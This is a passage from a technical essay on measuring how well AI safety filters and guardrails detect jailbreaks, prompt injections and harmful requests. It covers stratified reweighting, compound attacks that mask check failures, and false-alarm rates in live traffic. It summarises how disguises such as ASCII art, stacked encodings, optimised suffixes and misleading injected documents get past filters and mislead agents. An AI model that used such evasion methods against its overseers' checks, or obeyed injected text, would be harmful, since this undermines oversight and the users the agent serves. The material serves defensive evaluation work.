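| EU data protection law | 60.2% | 3.4% | 90.2% | 87.8% |
| Finance | 82.8% | 60.6% | 77.1% | 86.0% |
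| Law | 86.6% | 65.8% | 63.8% | 74.3% |
| Education | 31.4% | 23.1% | 65.2% | 84.4% |
| Code generation | 36.0% | 29.0% | 50.3% | 54.6% |
| Cybersecurity | 86.2% | 75.9% | 86.2% | 90.0% |

LlamaGuard 4 detects less than the older LlamaGuard 2 in six of these seven fields. On a test based on Instagram's policies, the average F1 over 23 risk categories rose from 0.294 for the first LlamaGuard to 0.605 for the fourth, but F1 for hate speech fell from 0.777 to 0.734 between the third version and the fourth. Kang and colleagues therefore recommend reporting common and emerging risks separately.

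LlamaGuard 2 detected 86.6% of the harmful legal items, the highest rate of all 19 filters, but its F1 for law is only 0.622. Because the dataset has about as many harmless items as harmful ones, these figures imply that LlamaGuard 2 also flagged roughly nine in ten of the harmless legal items. A high detection rate in one stratum can come from blocking nearly everything on that subject, and testers need harmless items in every stratum to find this out.

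The same problem affects the ASCII art results in BELLS-O. The median detection rate was 11.6% for ASCII art, compared with 73.9% to 96.0% for the other types of disguise. Only two of the 19 filters, PIGuard and LLM Guard, caught more than half of the ASCII art. Waibl and colleagues found that PIGuard also flagged 88% of the harmless requests written in ASCII art, and LLM Guard flagged 100%.

Poor results on one type of disguise can also make an overall score too low. GPT-5.2 caught 84.4% of the attacks in this test, but that figure describes no single type well, because it caught 11.6% of the ASCII art and at least 88.8% of every other type. ASCII art makes up about a ninth of the test because Waibl and colleagues gave each type roughly the same number of items. If it made up 1% of real attacks and the other types had equal shares, the reweighted overall rate would be about 93%.

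### Differences within a stratum

Reweighting corrects the mix of attack types but relies on the filter catching synthetic and real attacks of the same type equally often. Suppose the hypothetical filter catches 70% of the testers' prompt injections but only 50% of real ones. Its overall catch rate on real attacks would then be 67%, well below the reweighted interval of 75.5% to 82.5%.

The total error of 19 points has two parts. Let v be a stratum's share of the test, w its share of real attacks, p the detection rate on synthetic attacks and r the rate on real ones. Then:

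test score − real rate = Σ(v − w)p + Σw(p − r)

The first sum is the error from the wrong mix, which is 7 points here, and reweighting removes it. The second is the error within strata, which is 12 points. The testers can't detect this second error from their own results, because calculating it requires real attacks.

The two errors can also cancel. If the filter caught 85% of real prompt injections, its real overall rate would be 88%, which is closer to the original 86% than to the reweighted 79%. This could happen in practice, because most of the filters in Sangfor's tests caught a larger share of production attacks in classical Chinese than of reproduced ones.

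Filters' results on different datasets suggest that large differences within a stratum are common. On the two datasets that Waibl and colleagues used, a version of Prompt Guard 2 caught 22.8% and 93.5% of the injections, with a false-positive rate of 0.3% or less on both. General models showed a similar gap, possibly because of the wording of the question they were given, but wording can't explain Prompt Guard 2's gap because it is a dedicated detector that receives no question.

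On datasets left out of training, Fomin's classifiers caught 69.7% of harmful requests, 71.2% of jailbreaks and 66.7% of indirect injections. These rates are so similar that no reweighting of the three categories could change their average much. But the 69.7% combines 90.8% on AdvBench and 42.8% on HarmBench, two public collections of harmful requests. If real harmful requests resemble those in HarmBench, 69.7% overstates the detection rate by about 27 points.

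### Choosing the strata

In a good stratum, the filter catches about the same share of every kind of attack, and testers can estimate what share of real attacks belongs to the stratum. These aims conflict because smaller strata tend to be more uniform, but their shares of real attacks are harder to estimate.

Dividing attacks by check is a sensible start. Each check usually has its own rules or model, so developers can use a low score to identify what to repair. Operators may also have incident records that name the policy an attack broke.

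Splitting results by disguise can reveal larger differences. Kang and colleagues collected harmful items that five leading filters had all flagged, then used an optimisation method to add text that might get each item past them. Of the altered items, 93% got past Granite Guardian 5B and 20% got past WildGuard. Reporting plain and disguised attacks separately would alert a buyer to such differences. However, it is hard to estimate how often real attackers use each disguise, since they may switch to stronger ones when simple ones fail.

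Detection also depends on language. In BELLS-O, the median dedicated detector caught 16.6% of attacks translated into less common languages, while the median general model caught 80.2%. An operator with many users who write in such languages needs a separate score for those languages, preferably on text that native speakers wrote.

Testers can't reweight results by source, because AdvBench and HarmBench don't correspond to any share of real attacks. But if a test already combines several sources, testers can compare them within each check without extra testing. A large gap between sources is a sign that the check's average depends on which source the testers used most.

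*A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (Fogliato, Patil and colleagues, 2024) proposes grouping items by how likely the model is to get them right. In tests of an image classifier, these groups generally gave more precise estimates than groups of similar images. Filter testers could likewise use a second filter's scores to sort attacks by difficulty, which would help them estimate their own filter's score on a large pool of attacks from a small labelled sample. This would help less with predicting the detection rate on real attacks, because they would still need to know what share of those attacks is difficult.

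### Strata that are too small

Four checks, nine types of disguise and five languages make 180 combinations, so a test of 1,000 attacks would have only five or six for each. Even 20 attacks per combination are too few for most purposes. If a filter catches 16 of the 20, its detection rate is 80%, with a 95% interval from about 58% to 92%. If it catches all 20, the margin formula gives that combination a variance of zero, which makes the overall interval too narrow.

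Even with 100 attacks per category, a filter's lowest score can be misleading. Waibl and colleagues have 100 harmful prompts in each category, which gives a margin of error of about nine points. If a filter truly caught 86% of the prompts in all eleven categories, its lowest score would still average about 80% by chance. A developer who always repairs the lowest-scoring category will therefore sometimes repair one with nothing wrong. Some gaps are too large for chance to explain. GPT-5.2, for example, caught 89.5% of harmful prompts overall but 64.4% of those containing hate speech.

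The number of items can also overstate how much information a stratum holds. One jailbreak set in BELLS-O has 8,233 attacks, all made from ten harmful requests. Waibl and colleagues estimate a design effect of about 53, so the set carries as much information as roughly 155 independent attacks.

Their main jailbreak set avoids this problem within each type of disguise, because each harmful request appears only once per type. But the same requests appear in every type, so the results for different types are not independent, and the margin formula will make a reweighted average look more precise than it is.

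### How many attacks each stratum needs

Once testers have estimated the real shares, they can write more attacks where these will improve the overall estimate most. Adding one attack to a stratum that has n of them reduces the variance by:

w² × p(1 − p) / (n(n + 1))

Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, show that adding each new item where this reduction is largest gives the lowest possible variance for any total. With 250 attacks for each check, one more prompt injection reduces the variance 84 times as much as one more jailbreak. The reductions become equal when n is roughly proportional to w√(p(1 − p)), a rule that statisticians call Neyman allocation. For the hypothetical mix, this product is 0.039 for harmful content, 0.030 for jailbreaks, 0.275 for prompt injections and 0.032 for private data. Dividing 1,000 attacks in these proportions gives the last row of the table:

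| Allocation | Harmful content | Jailbreak | Prompt injection | Private data | Margin for reweighted rate | Margin for jailbreak check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | ±3.5 points | ±3.7 points |
| By real share | 200 | 100 | 600 | 100 | ±2.4 points | ±5.9 points |
| Neyman | 104 | 80 | 730 | 86 | ±2.3 points | ±6.6 points |

An equal split would need about 2,230 attacks to match Neyman allocation's precision. With 1,000 attacks, an equal split is less precise here than a random sample from a pool with the real mix, which would give a margin of 2.5 points. Allocation by real share is never less precise than such a random sample, but *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* (2016) notes that equal allocation has no such guarantee.

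Most of the improvement comes from matching the real shares. Neyman allocation adds little in this example, and it requires the detection rates that the test is supposed to measure. Fogliato and colleagues found that it can be less precise than simple random sampling when testers guess these rates wrong, so they recommend allocating by share as the default.

A small trial run can estimate variance badly. If testers try ten harmful-content attacks first, the hypothetical filter will catch all ten about two times in three. The measured variance is then zero, so a rule that follows it mechanically would add no more attacks to that stratum. Morikawa and colleagues avoid this by drawing a plausible variance for each stratum at random, from a range that narrows as results come in, so a stratum with few results can still get more. In their test on a real dataset, this method reduced the mean squared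 error by roughly 7–14% compared with equal allocation. Rules that relied on the trial run could do more than ten times worse than the ideal.

Some test items may also take more work to produce than others. A realistic prompt injection might require a whole document and a simulated agent, while a harmful request takes one sentence. If each item in a stratum takes c units of work, the best number of items for that stratum is proportional to w√(p(1 − p)) /√c. If prompt injections took four times as much work as the other attacks, their share of the test would fall from 73% to 57%.

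An equal split is still a good choice for judging each check separately, because Neyman allocation leaves only 80 jailbreaks and nearly doubles the margin for the jailbreak check. An equal split is also safer when nobody knows the real mix of attacks. If jailbreaks turned out to be 60% of real attacks and prompt injections 10%, the reweighted rate would have a margin of 4.1 points under the Neyman allocation in the table and 2.4 points under the equal split.

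No allocation corrects an error within a stratum, since more prompt injections from the same generator only measure the 70% more precisely.

### Attacks that fit no stratum

The formula for the reweighted rate assumes that every real attack belongs to one of the strata. If a share u does not, and the filter catches an unknown share q of those attacks, the overall rate is:

(1 − u) × reweighted rate + u × q

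Attacks that disrupt a service by making the model waste computing power would fit none of the four checks. If 10% of real attacks fit none of them, the hypothetical filter's overall rate could be anywhere from 71% to 81%.

Fomin's results suggest that testers can't reliably fill the gap with the rate for a similar type of attack. His classifiers correctly identified 71.1% of harmful requests when he left out one dataset at a time, but only 44.6% when he left out every dataset of harmful requests. For jailbreaks, the same change shifted the rate by only one point. Reporting an "other" stratum is more honest, but its detection rate applies only to the mixture of attacks that the testers put there.

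### Labels for each check

To score checks separately, testers need to know which ones should fire on each item. OpenAI's *Guardrails Evaluation Tool* documentation describes a format in which every item has an identifier, the text to test and a list of "expected triggers" that pairs each check's name with true or false. For instance, a message that contains someone's email address has "true" for personal data and "false" for moderation.

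Testers can then calculate a check's detection rate from the items marked true for it, and its false-positive rate from those marked false. In the hypothetical test, each check has 250 attacks that should trigger it and 750 that should not, plus any harmless messages. Testers can also use the labels to tell a correct block from a lucky one. If the injection check misses an attack but the private-data check fires on it by mistake, the filter as a whole blocks the attack, and testers can record one miss and one false alarm. The format also lets them mark an item that should trigger several checks.

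Splitting results by check type takes more work than labelling each item as harmful or harmless. OpenAI recommends testing one stage of a filter at a time, such as its input checks, because a test of several stages needs labels for every check in all of them. A developer who adds a new check must also label the old items for it. Some of those items may well break the new policy, and if their missing labels were treated as "false", the test would count the check's correct detections as false alarms.

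Even a complete set of labels leaves some errors undetected. For prompt injection, an item in OpenAI's format can be a whole conversation, such as the earlier example of the weather request and the money transfer. The label applies to the whole conversation and doesn't identify the money transfer as the violation, so a check that wrongly flagged the weather lookup would get credit for a correct detection.

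## What do compound attacks reveal that single attacks hide?

Every attack in the hypothetical test breaks only one policy, so even separate scores for each check don't measure how the checks perform when a message breaks several policies at once. For example, a web page might tell an AI agent to abandon the user's task and to play a character without restrictions, which breaks both the prompt-injection policy and the jailbreak policy. Testers write compound attacks, which combine several violations or disguises, to find out whether each check still works.

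### Types of compound attack

A multi-violation attack, such as the web page, breaks the policies of two or more checks and tests whether one violation makes another harder to detect. A stacked-technique attack hides a single violation under several disguises, for example by putting a request for a phishing email into a role-play scenario and then encoding the whole text. It tests whether a check can recognise the violation under all of them.

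Whether an attack breaks one policy or several depends on how the filter's developers divided up their policies. For example, a weather tool's response that contains a user's bank balance could break one policy in one vendor's filter and two in another's. Testers therefore need to label compound attacks by the policies of the filter they are testing.

A compound attack puts everything into one message, unlike an attack split over several. Some users in the Cisco Talos logs divided a task between sessions so that no single request looked harmful. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes similar problems in automated workflows. In one type, a running total exceeds a limit that no single step enforces, as when an agent makes many small payments that together exceed a budget. The paper's detector adds up the amounts over the whole workflow. A filter that reads one message at a time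 can't do this, so its score on compound attacks doesn't measure how it would handle attacks split over several messages.

### Masking

Suppose the testers write 200 more attacks, each of which breaks both the jailbreak and the injection policy. On single attacks, the jailbreak check caught 90% and the injection check caught 70%. If the two checks keep these rates and miss attacks independently, the share that at least one of them catches is:

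1 − (1 − 0.9) × (1 − 0.7) = 97%

The filter should then block 194 of the 200, but it blocks only 170, or 85%. The results for each check show why:

| | Injection check fires | Injection check misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak check fires | 50 | 70 | 120 |
| Jailbreak check misses | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

The jailbreak check's detection rate has fallen from 90% to 60%, and the injection check's from 70% to 50%. Someone who saw only the overall score would probably not suspect this, because the filter blocked 80% of the single jailbreaks and injections (400 of 500) and 85% of the compound attacks, which looks like a small improvement. This is masking, in which one check's success hides another's failure because the testers score only the overall verdict.

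To detect masking, testers need to record whether any check fired on each compound attack and which relevant checks did. The first result measures how often the filter blocks these attacks, and the second measures how well each check works on them.

An overall score below the predicted 97% could mean that the checks have become weaker or that they tend to miss the same attacks. Overlapping misses can't explain the whole shortfall here, because the filter blocks at least as many attacks as its better check catches. If the jailbreak check still caught 90%, the filter would block at least 180 attacks, however much the misses overlapped.

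However, the difference between 90% and 85% has a margin of error of about six points, so it could be due to chance. The drops of 30 and 20 points in the separate scores have margins of about eight and nine points, so they are much stronger evidence that the checks got worse.

The two checks also tended to miss different attacks, which partly made up for their lower detection rates. If their misses had been independent, the filter would have blocked 80% of the attacks at detection rates of 60% and 50%. It actually blocked 85%, because only 30 attacks got past both checks instead of the expected 40.

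Masking can be harmful even when the filter blocks the attack, because 120 of the 170 blocked attacks triggered only one of the two checks. If the operator turned off the jailbreak check because of false alarms, the filter would block only 50% of these attacks. The same would happen if an attacker found a wording that the jailbreak check misses.

*Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026) gives an example of one defence hiding the absence of another. The study tested combinations of defences against OWASP's ten main risks for language-model applications. With only usage limits switched on, the system passed the test for disclosure of sensitive information, although those limits were meant to prevent excessive use of resources. The test sends a series of requests to extract a secret, and the limit on requests from one address stopped the series before the secret could leak. An attacker who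 sent the requests more slowly might well have succeeded.

The attack in that example was not compound, but the scoring problem is the same. The study calls this protection coincidental and reports both the overall coverage and which defence stopped each threat.

### Scoring a compound attack fairly

The detection rates in the hypothetical example may be lower because the testers wrote harder jailbreaks for the compound set than for the original test, not because combining the violations weakened the checks. Testers can avoid this problem with a matched design, in which they write each attack in three versions (the jailbreak alone, the injection alone, and both together) and keep the wording of each part the same. If the jailbreak check catches the jailbreak alone but misses it in the compound version, the added injection is the likely cause.

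An addition could have this effect in several ways. A second violation makes the message longer, so the first is a smaller part of the text. A role-play scenario can make an instruction to the agent look like dialogue. A check may be unable to read an encoded passage that it would have recognised in plain text.

Testers also need to run every check on every attack. Many systems stop as soon as one check fires, which saves time in live use but distorts a test. If the jailbreak check ran first in the hypothetical example, it would block 120 attacks, and the injection check would run on only the other 80 and catch 50 of them. A tester who divided 50 by 200 would report a detection rate of 25%, and one who divided 50 by 80 would report 62.5%, but the injection check's real rate on the full set is 50%.

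### Stacked disguises can be easier to catch

More layers don't necessarily make an attack harder to detect. The best evidence comes from the Behavior Elicitation Tool (BET) from the company PRISM Eval, which Waibl and colleagues used for one of the jailbreak sets in BELLS-O. Of BET's 148 building blocks, 73 change how a request is framed, such as by encoding it or placing it in a fictional world, and 75 change how it is expressed, such as by putting it in the past tense or adding distracting text.

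The researchers used 843 configurations of these blocks: single blocks, pairs, and random combinations of three or more. They applied them to ten harmful requests and one harmless one, which produced 9,069 prompts, because some configurations didn't work with every request. The table gives the detection rates for one, two, and three or more blocks, followed by the false-positive rates:

| Filter | Detection, one | Detection, two | Detection, three or more | False positives, one | False positives, two | False positives, three or more |
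|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1% | 94.2% | 97.0% | 0.7% | 3.6% | 16.1% |
| Ministral 3B | 84.3% | 86.4% | 82.9% | 32.4% | 28.1% | 46.6% |
| PIGuard | 68.2% | 82.7% | 95.2% | 70.3% | 86.0% | 95.3% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 26.1% | 41.3% | 57.1% | 32.4% | 46.2% | 64.9% |
| Median of 14 general models | 85.3% | 88.6% | 88.5% | 2.8% | 5.6% | 23.2% |
| Median of 5 dedicated detectors | 58.9% | 64.1% | 78.8% | 51.7% | 58.4% | 76.6% |

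Of the 19 filters, all but Ministral 3B caught a larger share of the attacks with three or more blocks than of those with one. But all 19 also flagged the harmless request more often when it had three or more blocks.

The dedicated detectors appear to react to the disguise rather than the harm. PIGuard and the smaller Prompt Guard model flagged the disguised harmless request at least as often as the disguised harmful ones at every level. Their higher detection rates seem to come from the extra layers, each of which gives them another chance to detect a disguise.

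The independence calculation fits this explanation fairly well. The smaller Prompt Guard model caught 26.1% of the attacks with one block. If each block gave it a separate 26.1% chance of catching the attack, it would catch 45% of the attacks with two blocks and 60% of those with three. It caught 41% of those with two and 57% of those with three or more. By the same calculation, GPT-5.2 should have caught more than 99% of the attacks with two blocks, but it caught 94.2%, possibly because it responds mainly to the harmful request, which stays the same however many blocks the attack has.

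Testers could more easily check whether a classifier had recognised an attack's harmful goal or only its disguise if it predicted the two separately. SecWest's *Teaching a Model to Read the Attacker's Goal*, the description of a conference talk, presents a classifier that predicts whether a prompt is harmful, what its goal is and which framing disguises it. Its developers test it with automated agents that wrap attacks in several framings at once.

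Stacking can also make an attack less useful to the attacker, because an encoded role-play scenario may confuse the protected model as much as the filter. A filter with a high detection rate on stacked attacks may therefore be catching many that would have failed anyway.

### Few requests, many disguises

The BET results provide much less information than one might expect from 9,069 prompts. If a filter recognises one of the ten harmful requests unusually easily, this affects the results for about 823 attacks.

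A standard formula for the design effect explains why the 8,233 harmful prompts are worth only about 155 independent ones:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of attacks built on each request, and ρ is the correlation between the results of two attacks built on the same request. The design effect of about 53 implies a correlation of only about 0.06. A correlation that small would hardly matter with two or three attacks per request, but each attack in this dataset shares its request with more than 800 others.

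Adding more disguises would therefore help very little. With ten times as many configurations and the same requests, the effective sample would grow from about 155 to 158. Doubling the number of requests would roughly double it. GPT-5.4 detected 91.8% of the attacks, but the small effective sample gives a 95% interval from 83.7% to 99.8%. If the attacks had been independent, the interval would have extended only about 0.6 points either side.

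Comparisons between one, two and more blocks are probably more reliable than the detection rates, because the same ten requests appear at each level. But the set has only one request from each category of harm, so it can't show whether stacking works better for some categories than for others.

### The task-tampering benchmark

*Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, November 2026), a benchmark from Amazon, also compares single and compound attacks, but it tests agents, not filters. It contains 90 cases in which an attacker tries to change the result of a task the agent is already doing. In one case, a buyer asks for a refund of $1,074.99, although the platform's records authorise $899.99. The attacker puts misleading text into a document the agent has to read, rather than giving the agent a new task.

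The researchers defined six ways to influence the decision, such as giving the agent a false rule or misstating the facts. Their 1,343 single attacks each use one of the six, with up to three versions of each per case. Every case also has one compound attack that combines several reasons for the same harmful result. The table gives the average success rates against five models, with no defence and with a defence that detects suspicious text and removes it before the agent reads it:

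| What the attack targets | No defence | Detect and remove |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's objective | 15.0% | 2.4% |
| The rule for deciding | 21.2% | 5.4% |
| The expected consequences | 13.7% | 2.7% |
| The available actions | 19.0% | 3.9% |
| The meaning of what the agent reads | 12.4% | 9.5% |
| The current facts | 18.6% | 12.1% |
| Several of these (compound) | 21.8% | 14.0% |

The compound attacks had the highest success rate in both columns, but only by small margins. Without a defence, the 95% interval for their success rate was 16% to 28%, and attacks on the decision rule did almost as well. Under some of the other defences, at least one kind of single attack succeeded more often than the compound attacks.

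Comparing averages over all cases is also somewhat unfair, because some cases have no valid single attack of certain kinds. In the 37 cases that have all six kinds, compound attacks succeeded 21.1% of the time and attacks on the current facts 21.8%. Combining several reasons therefore seems to work about as well as using only the best one.

The defence changes the comparison more. It cut the average success rate of single attacks from 16.7% to 6.1%, a fall of almost two-thirds, but cut the rate for compound attacks by only about a third. A tester who used only single attacks would have overestimated how well the defence worked against compound attacks. But the success rate of single attacks on the current facts also fell by only about a third, so the compound attacks may succeed because of false statements of fact that the defence has trouble recognising.

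In one published case, the compound attack was weaker than a single one. A buyer complains that a camera takes about 8 pictures a second instead of the listed 20, and the seller wants the agent to refuse a refund. The seller's compound attack, a long criticism of the buyer's test methods, failed against all five models. A single attack, which falsely claims that the manufacturer's service centre tested the camera and found no defect, succeeded against three.

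The compound attack in that case doesn't contain the false service report, so it is not simply the single attack with more text. This makes it hard to say whether combining arguments weakened the attack or whether the researchers chose weaker arguments. Zhang and colleagues separated these explanations better in another experiment, where they kept each single attack word for word and added supporting text that could not have justified the harmful result on its own.

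The added text changed success rates under the defence by at most 1.1 percentage points for any kind of attack. In a further version, the researchers rewrote the supporting text to make it harder to detect. The share of attacks flagged by a separate detector, a language model, then fell by 4 to 14 percentage points, depending on the kind of attack, although each original attack was still there in full. Extra text can therefore make a detector miss an attack it would otherwise have caught. But for most kinds of attack, the rewritten version did not raise the success rate under the defence.

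These are success rates for attacks on agents, and an agent can ignore a misleading claim even when no filter detects it. The benchmark gives good reason to test compound attacks separately, but its success rates don't measure how often a filter detects attacks.

### Which combinations to test

The number of possible combinations grows quickly. Four checks give six pairs, four groups of three and one group of four. BET's 148 building blocks give 10,878 pairs. Its two-block prompts cover about 390 of these, or less than 4%, although its larger combinations include some other pairs.

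Software testers have a similar problem when a program has too many settings to try every combination. One common approach, pairwise testing, is to include every pair of settings in at least one test. Testers who use it assume that most failures depend on only one or two settings.

Testing every pair instead of every combination can take far fewer attacks. The earlier example, with four checks, nine disguises and five languages, has 180 combinations. Pairing every disguise with every language takes at least 45 of these, and 45 are enough to cover all the other pairs too. To choose them, a tester can number the disguises and languages, add the two numbers for each pair, and use the remainder after dividing by four to select the check. With 20 attacks per combination, the test would need 900 attacks instead of 3,600.

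*RACC* (2026) applies the idea to safety tests for language models. It represents each test prompt by the safety-related concepts the prompt activates inside a model, then measures which pairs of concepts occur together somewhere in the test set. The paper argues that complex attacks often exploit uncommon combinations, and it counts pairs because counting every larger combination would be impractical. A high score shows that a test set is varied, but it doesn't measure whether a filter catches the attacks in it.

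Safety filters may not satisfy the assumption behind pairwise testing. A filter based on a language model has no fixed list of settings, and its response to three disguises could differ from its response to any two. Pairs are still a sensible place to start because they are less prone to masking than larger combinations. If a filter detects one of three disguises and blocks the attack, testers can't tell whether the other two would have got past it together, and if it lets the attack through, they don't know which combination was responsible.

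For the hypothetical filter, the 200 compound attacks cover only one of the six pairs of checks. Testers could cover all six with 50 attacks per pair, 300 in total. The margin of error for each check would then be about 14 points. That is too wide for a precise estimate but narrow enough to detect a drop as large as the jailbreak check's 30 points.

### Rare attacks and separate scores

One objection is that compound attacks may be rare in practice, so testing them wastes effort on a problem few filters have. The Talos logs partly support this, since many of the attackers got what they wanted with a simple excuse. If only 2% of real attacks were compound and the filter missed every one, its overall detection rate would fall by less than two percentage points.

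Skilled attackers do combine strategies. Some of the attacks in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, most of which came from experienced testers, stack several. This shows that compound attacks are possible against deployed safeguards, but not how often criminals use them. Compound attacks could become more common if better filters stopped simpler ones.

Compound attacks test whether checks still work when violations or disguises occur together, much as a car maker tests braking on ice even if most journeys are on dry roads. Finding that the jailbreak check drops from 90% to 60% is useful to a developer however common or rare compound attacks are in real traffic. But testers should not include the result in an estimate of real-world performance unless they know how common these attacks are and can weight them accordingly.

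Combining the two kinds of attack in one score would lose this information. With the 200 compound attacks added to the original 1,000, the filter blocks 1,030 of 1,200, or 85.8%, almost the same as the original 86%. The jailbreak check's pooled detection rate would fall from 90% to 77%, but that figure depends on how many compound attacks the testers wrote. With 1,000 compound attacks and the same detection rates, it would be 66%. Separate scores of 90% on single attacks and 60% on compound ones don't depend on how many of each the testers wrote.

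## What would the test scores mean in live traffic?

The reweighted detection rate of 79% covers only attacks, but nearly everything a deployed filter screens is harmless. The chance that an alarm is correct therefore also depends on the false-positive rate and on prevalence, the share of live traffic that is an attack.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose the hypothetical filter screens one million requests, 0.1% of them attacks, and has a false-positive rate of 0.5%. It catches 790 of the 1,000 attacks but also flags 4,995 of the 999,000 harmless requests, so only 13.7% of its 5,785 alarms are for attacks. On a test set with equal numbers of attacks and harmless requests, that share would be 99.4% for the same filter.

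With π for prevalence, R for the detection rate and F for the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are real (the precision) is:

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

The table applies this to the same filter at different levels of prevalence:

| Prevalence | Precision | False alarms per attack caught |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.4% | 0.006 |
| 10% | 94.6% | 0.06 |
| 1% | 61.5% | 0.6 |
| 0.1% | 13.7% | 6.3 |
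| 0.01% | 1.6% | 63 |

When attacks are rare, false alarms affect precision far more than missed attacks do. At a prevalence of 0.1%, catching every attack would raise precision only from 13.7% to 16.7%, while halving the false-positive rate would raise it to 24%.

Axelsson (2000) made this argument about software that detects network intruders in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He imagined a small computer installation that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. He expected staff to start ignoring a system whose alarms were mostly false.

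Precision in practice can be even lower than in the example. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites a security operations centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01% corresponded to real attacks. Another 49% correctly matched a rule, but the activity had a legitimate business reason. Security teams respond to this volume of alerts by adding exceptions to their rules. In the rules the paper examined, 64.1% of the exceptions based on file paths relied on a bare filename, which an attacker can easily copy. If operators add similar exceptions to a safety filter after launch, its detection rate may fall below the rate measured in testing.

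Low precision is most damaging when a person reviews every alarm or when an alarm can get a user banned. If the filter only blocks the message, the false-positive rate is more useful, and here the filter blocks one harmless request in 200. The rate also depends on whether it is measured per message or per conversation. If errors on separate messages were independent, a harmless conversation of 20 messages would have a 9.5% chance of at least one false alarm.

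A single overall percentage doesn't show any of this. The hypothetical filter classifies 99.5% of the million requests correctly, but a filter that never flagged anything would get 99.9% right. NVIDIA's *Measuring the Effectiveness and Performance of AI Guardrails in Generative AI Applications* reports that, in a test with 215 curated interactions, a chatbot's detection of policy violations rose from 75% to 98.9% as its developers added filters. Without a false-positive rate, an operator can't work out from these figures how many alarms would be real.

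### Detection at very low false-positive rates

Since even a false-positive rate of 0.5% can be too high, testers need to know how much a filter still detects at stricter thresholds. Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025), in *PromptShield*, trained a prompt-injection detector and reported its detection rate at four low false-positive rates. The last three columns of the table apply those results to one million requests with 1,000 attacks:

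| False-positive rate | Detection rate | Attacks caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94.8% | 948 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 0.5% | 87.8% | 878 | 4,995 | 14.9% |
| 0.1% | 65.3% | 653 | 999 | 39.5% |
| 0.05% | 47.5% | 475 | 500 | 48.8% |

At the strictest threshold, the detector would miss more than half of the attacks, and about half of its alarms would still be false, despite its near-perfect AUC of 0.998.

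The older detectors in the comparison did much worse. Meta reports that its PromptGuard model detects 71% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%, but Jacob and colleagues found that it detected only 12.8% of attacks in their own data at the same false-positive rate. They acknowledge that they set the thresholds on the test data, which an operator can't do for future traffic, and recommend setting them on separate validation data.

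Measuring such low rates takes many harmless items. If a filter flags none of n harmless items, its false-positive rate could be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. A filter that flags none of 300 items could therefore have a rate of 1%, which would reduce the hypothetical filter's precision to 7.3%. Showing that the rate is below 0.05% takes about 6,000 harmless items with no false positives.

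### Realistic harmless items

Adding more harmless items won't help if they are the wrong kind. At a single threshold, Fomin's classifiers flagged 0.4% of the items in Dolly, a collection of general questions and instructions, 2.0% of those in another instruction dataset, 7.6% of a set of chatbot prompts, and 17.4% of the Enron emails mentioned earlier. If the hypothetical filter kept its detection rate of 79%, its precision would be 16.5% at the false-positive rate for Dolly and 0.5% at the rate for Enron.

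Testers can reweight false-positive rates by type of traffic, just as they reweight detection rates by type of attack. If 90% of a service's harmless traffic resembled Dolly and 10% resembled the emails, the overall false-positive rate would be 2.1%, and the emails would cause 83% of the false alarms, which a test without emails would miss.

Easy harmless items can also make the wrong filter look better. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang and colleagues scored each filter by the percentage of harmful items it blocked minus the percentage of harmless items it blocked. Two text filters scored 87 and 80 points when the harmless items were ordinary, but 22 and 71 when the harmless items were chosen to be difficult. The harmful items were the same in both tests, so the first filter must have blocked 65 percentage points more of the difficult harmless items than of the ordinary ones. An operator whose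 users often ask about security or medicine might well prefer the second filter. However, a test with only difficult harmless items would overstate false alarms for most services.

Which harmless items a test should include also depends on where the operator puts the filter. Jacob and colleagues argue that ordinary chat messages contain almost no prompt injections, because users have little reason to attack themselves, so an injection detector that screens chat must rarely flag a message. Adding chat messages to their detector's training data reduced false alarms on chat, but at the strictest threshold, detection of injections in application data fell from 70.9% to 53.7%. On a test that used only application data, the version trained without chat messages would have scored higher, even though it was worse for a chatbot.

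Using the same harmless traffic in training and testing can also hide false alarms. In the DARPA evaluation of intrusion detectors, detection fell sharply on new attacks, but false alarms did not rise correspondingly. Axelsson suspected this was because the evaluators had changed the attacks but not the ordinary traffic.

An operator can measure false alarms on live traffic with little labelling. When attacks are rare, most alarms are false, so the share of requests the filter flags (0.58% in the example) is only slightly higher than the false-positive rate. Labelling 500 randomly chosen alarms would estimate precision to within about three percentage points. Developers can do this before launch by running the filter without letting it block anything. Gao, Wu and colleagues (*PinSieve*, 2026) ran a content-quality model this way at Pinterest for three weeks, alongside the existing one.

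### Finding missed attacks

Missed attacks are much harder to count, because they are among the requests the filter passed. In the example, the filter passes 994,215 requests, including the 210 missed attacks. A random sample of 10,000 of these requests would contain about two attacks on average, and about one such sample in eight would contain none.

An audit that found exactly two missed attacks in its sample would be consistent with a total of about 24 to 720. Even if reviewers had correctly identified all 790 real alarms, the detection rate could be anywhere from 52% to 97%. In *Estimating the prevalence of rare events*, Yi Liu (2019) describes how YouTube measures violations and says that keeping the error to 20% or less requires roughly 100 positive labels. Reviewers would have to read about 470,000 randomly selected requests to find 100 missed attacks.

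Labellers would also have to make very few mistakes. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues calculate in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) that when 0.1% of items violate policy, wrongly labelling 0.1% of harmless items makes about half of the apparent violations false. Attacks make up only 0.02% of the requests that the hypothetical filter passes. With the same labelling error, an audit of 10,000 of these requests would produce about ten false findings and two real ones, and the estimated detection rate would fall from 79% to about 40%. Experts should therefore recheck every apparent attack, only about twelve in this case.

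Reports of missed attacks from users or security staff are cheaper than an audit, but they can only put a ceiling on the detection rate. If T is the number of attacks caught and C the number of confirmed misses, then:

detection rate ≤ T / (T + C)

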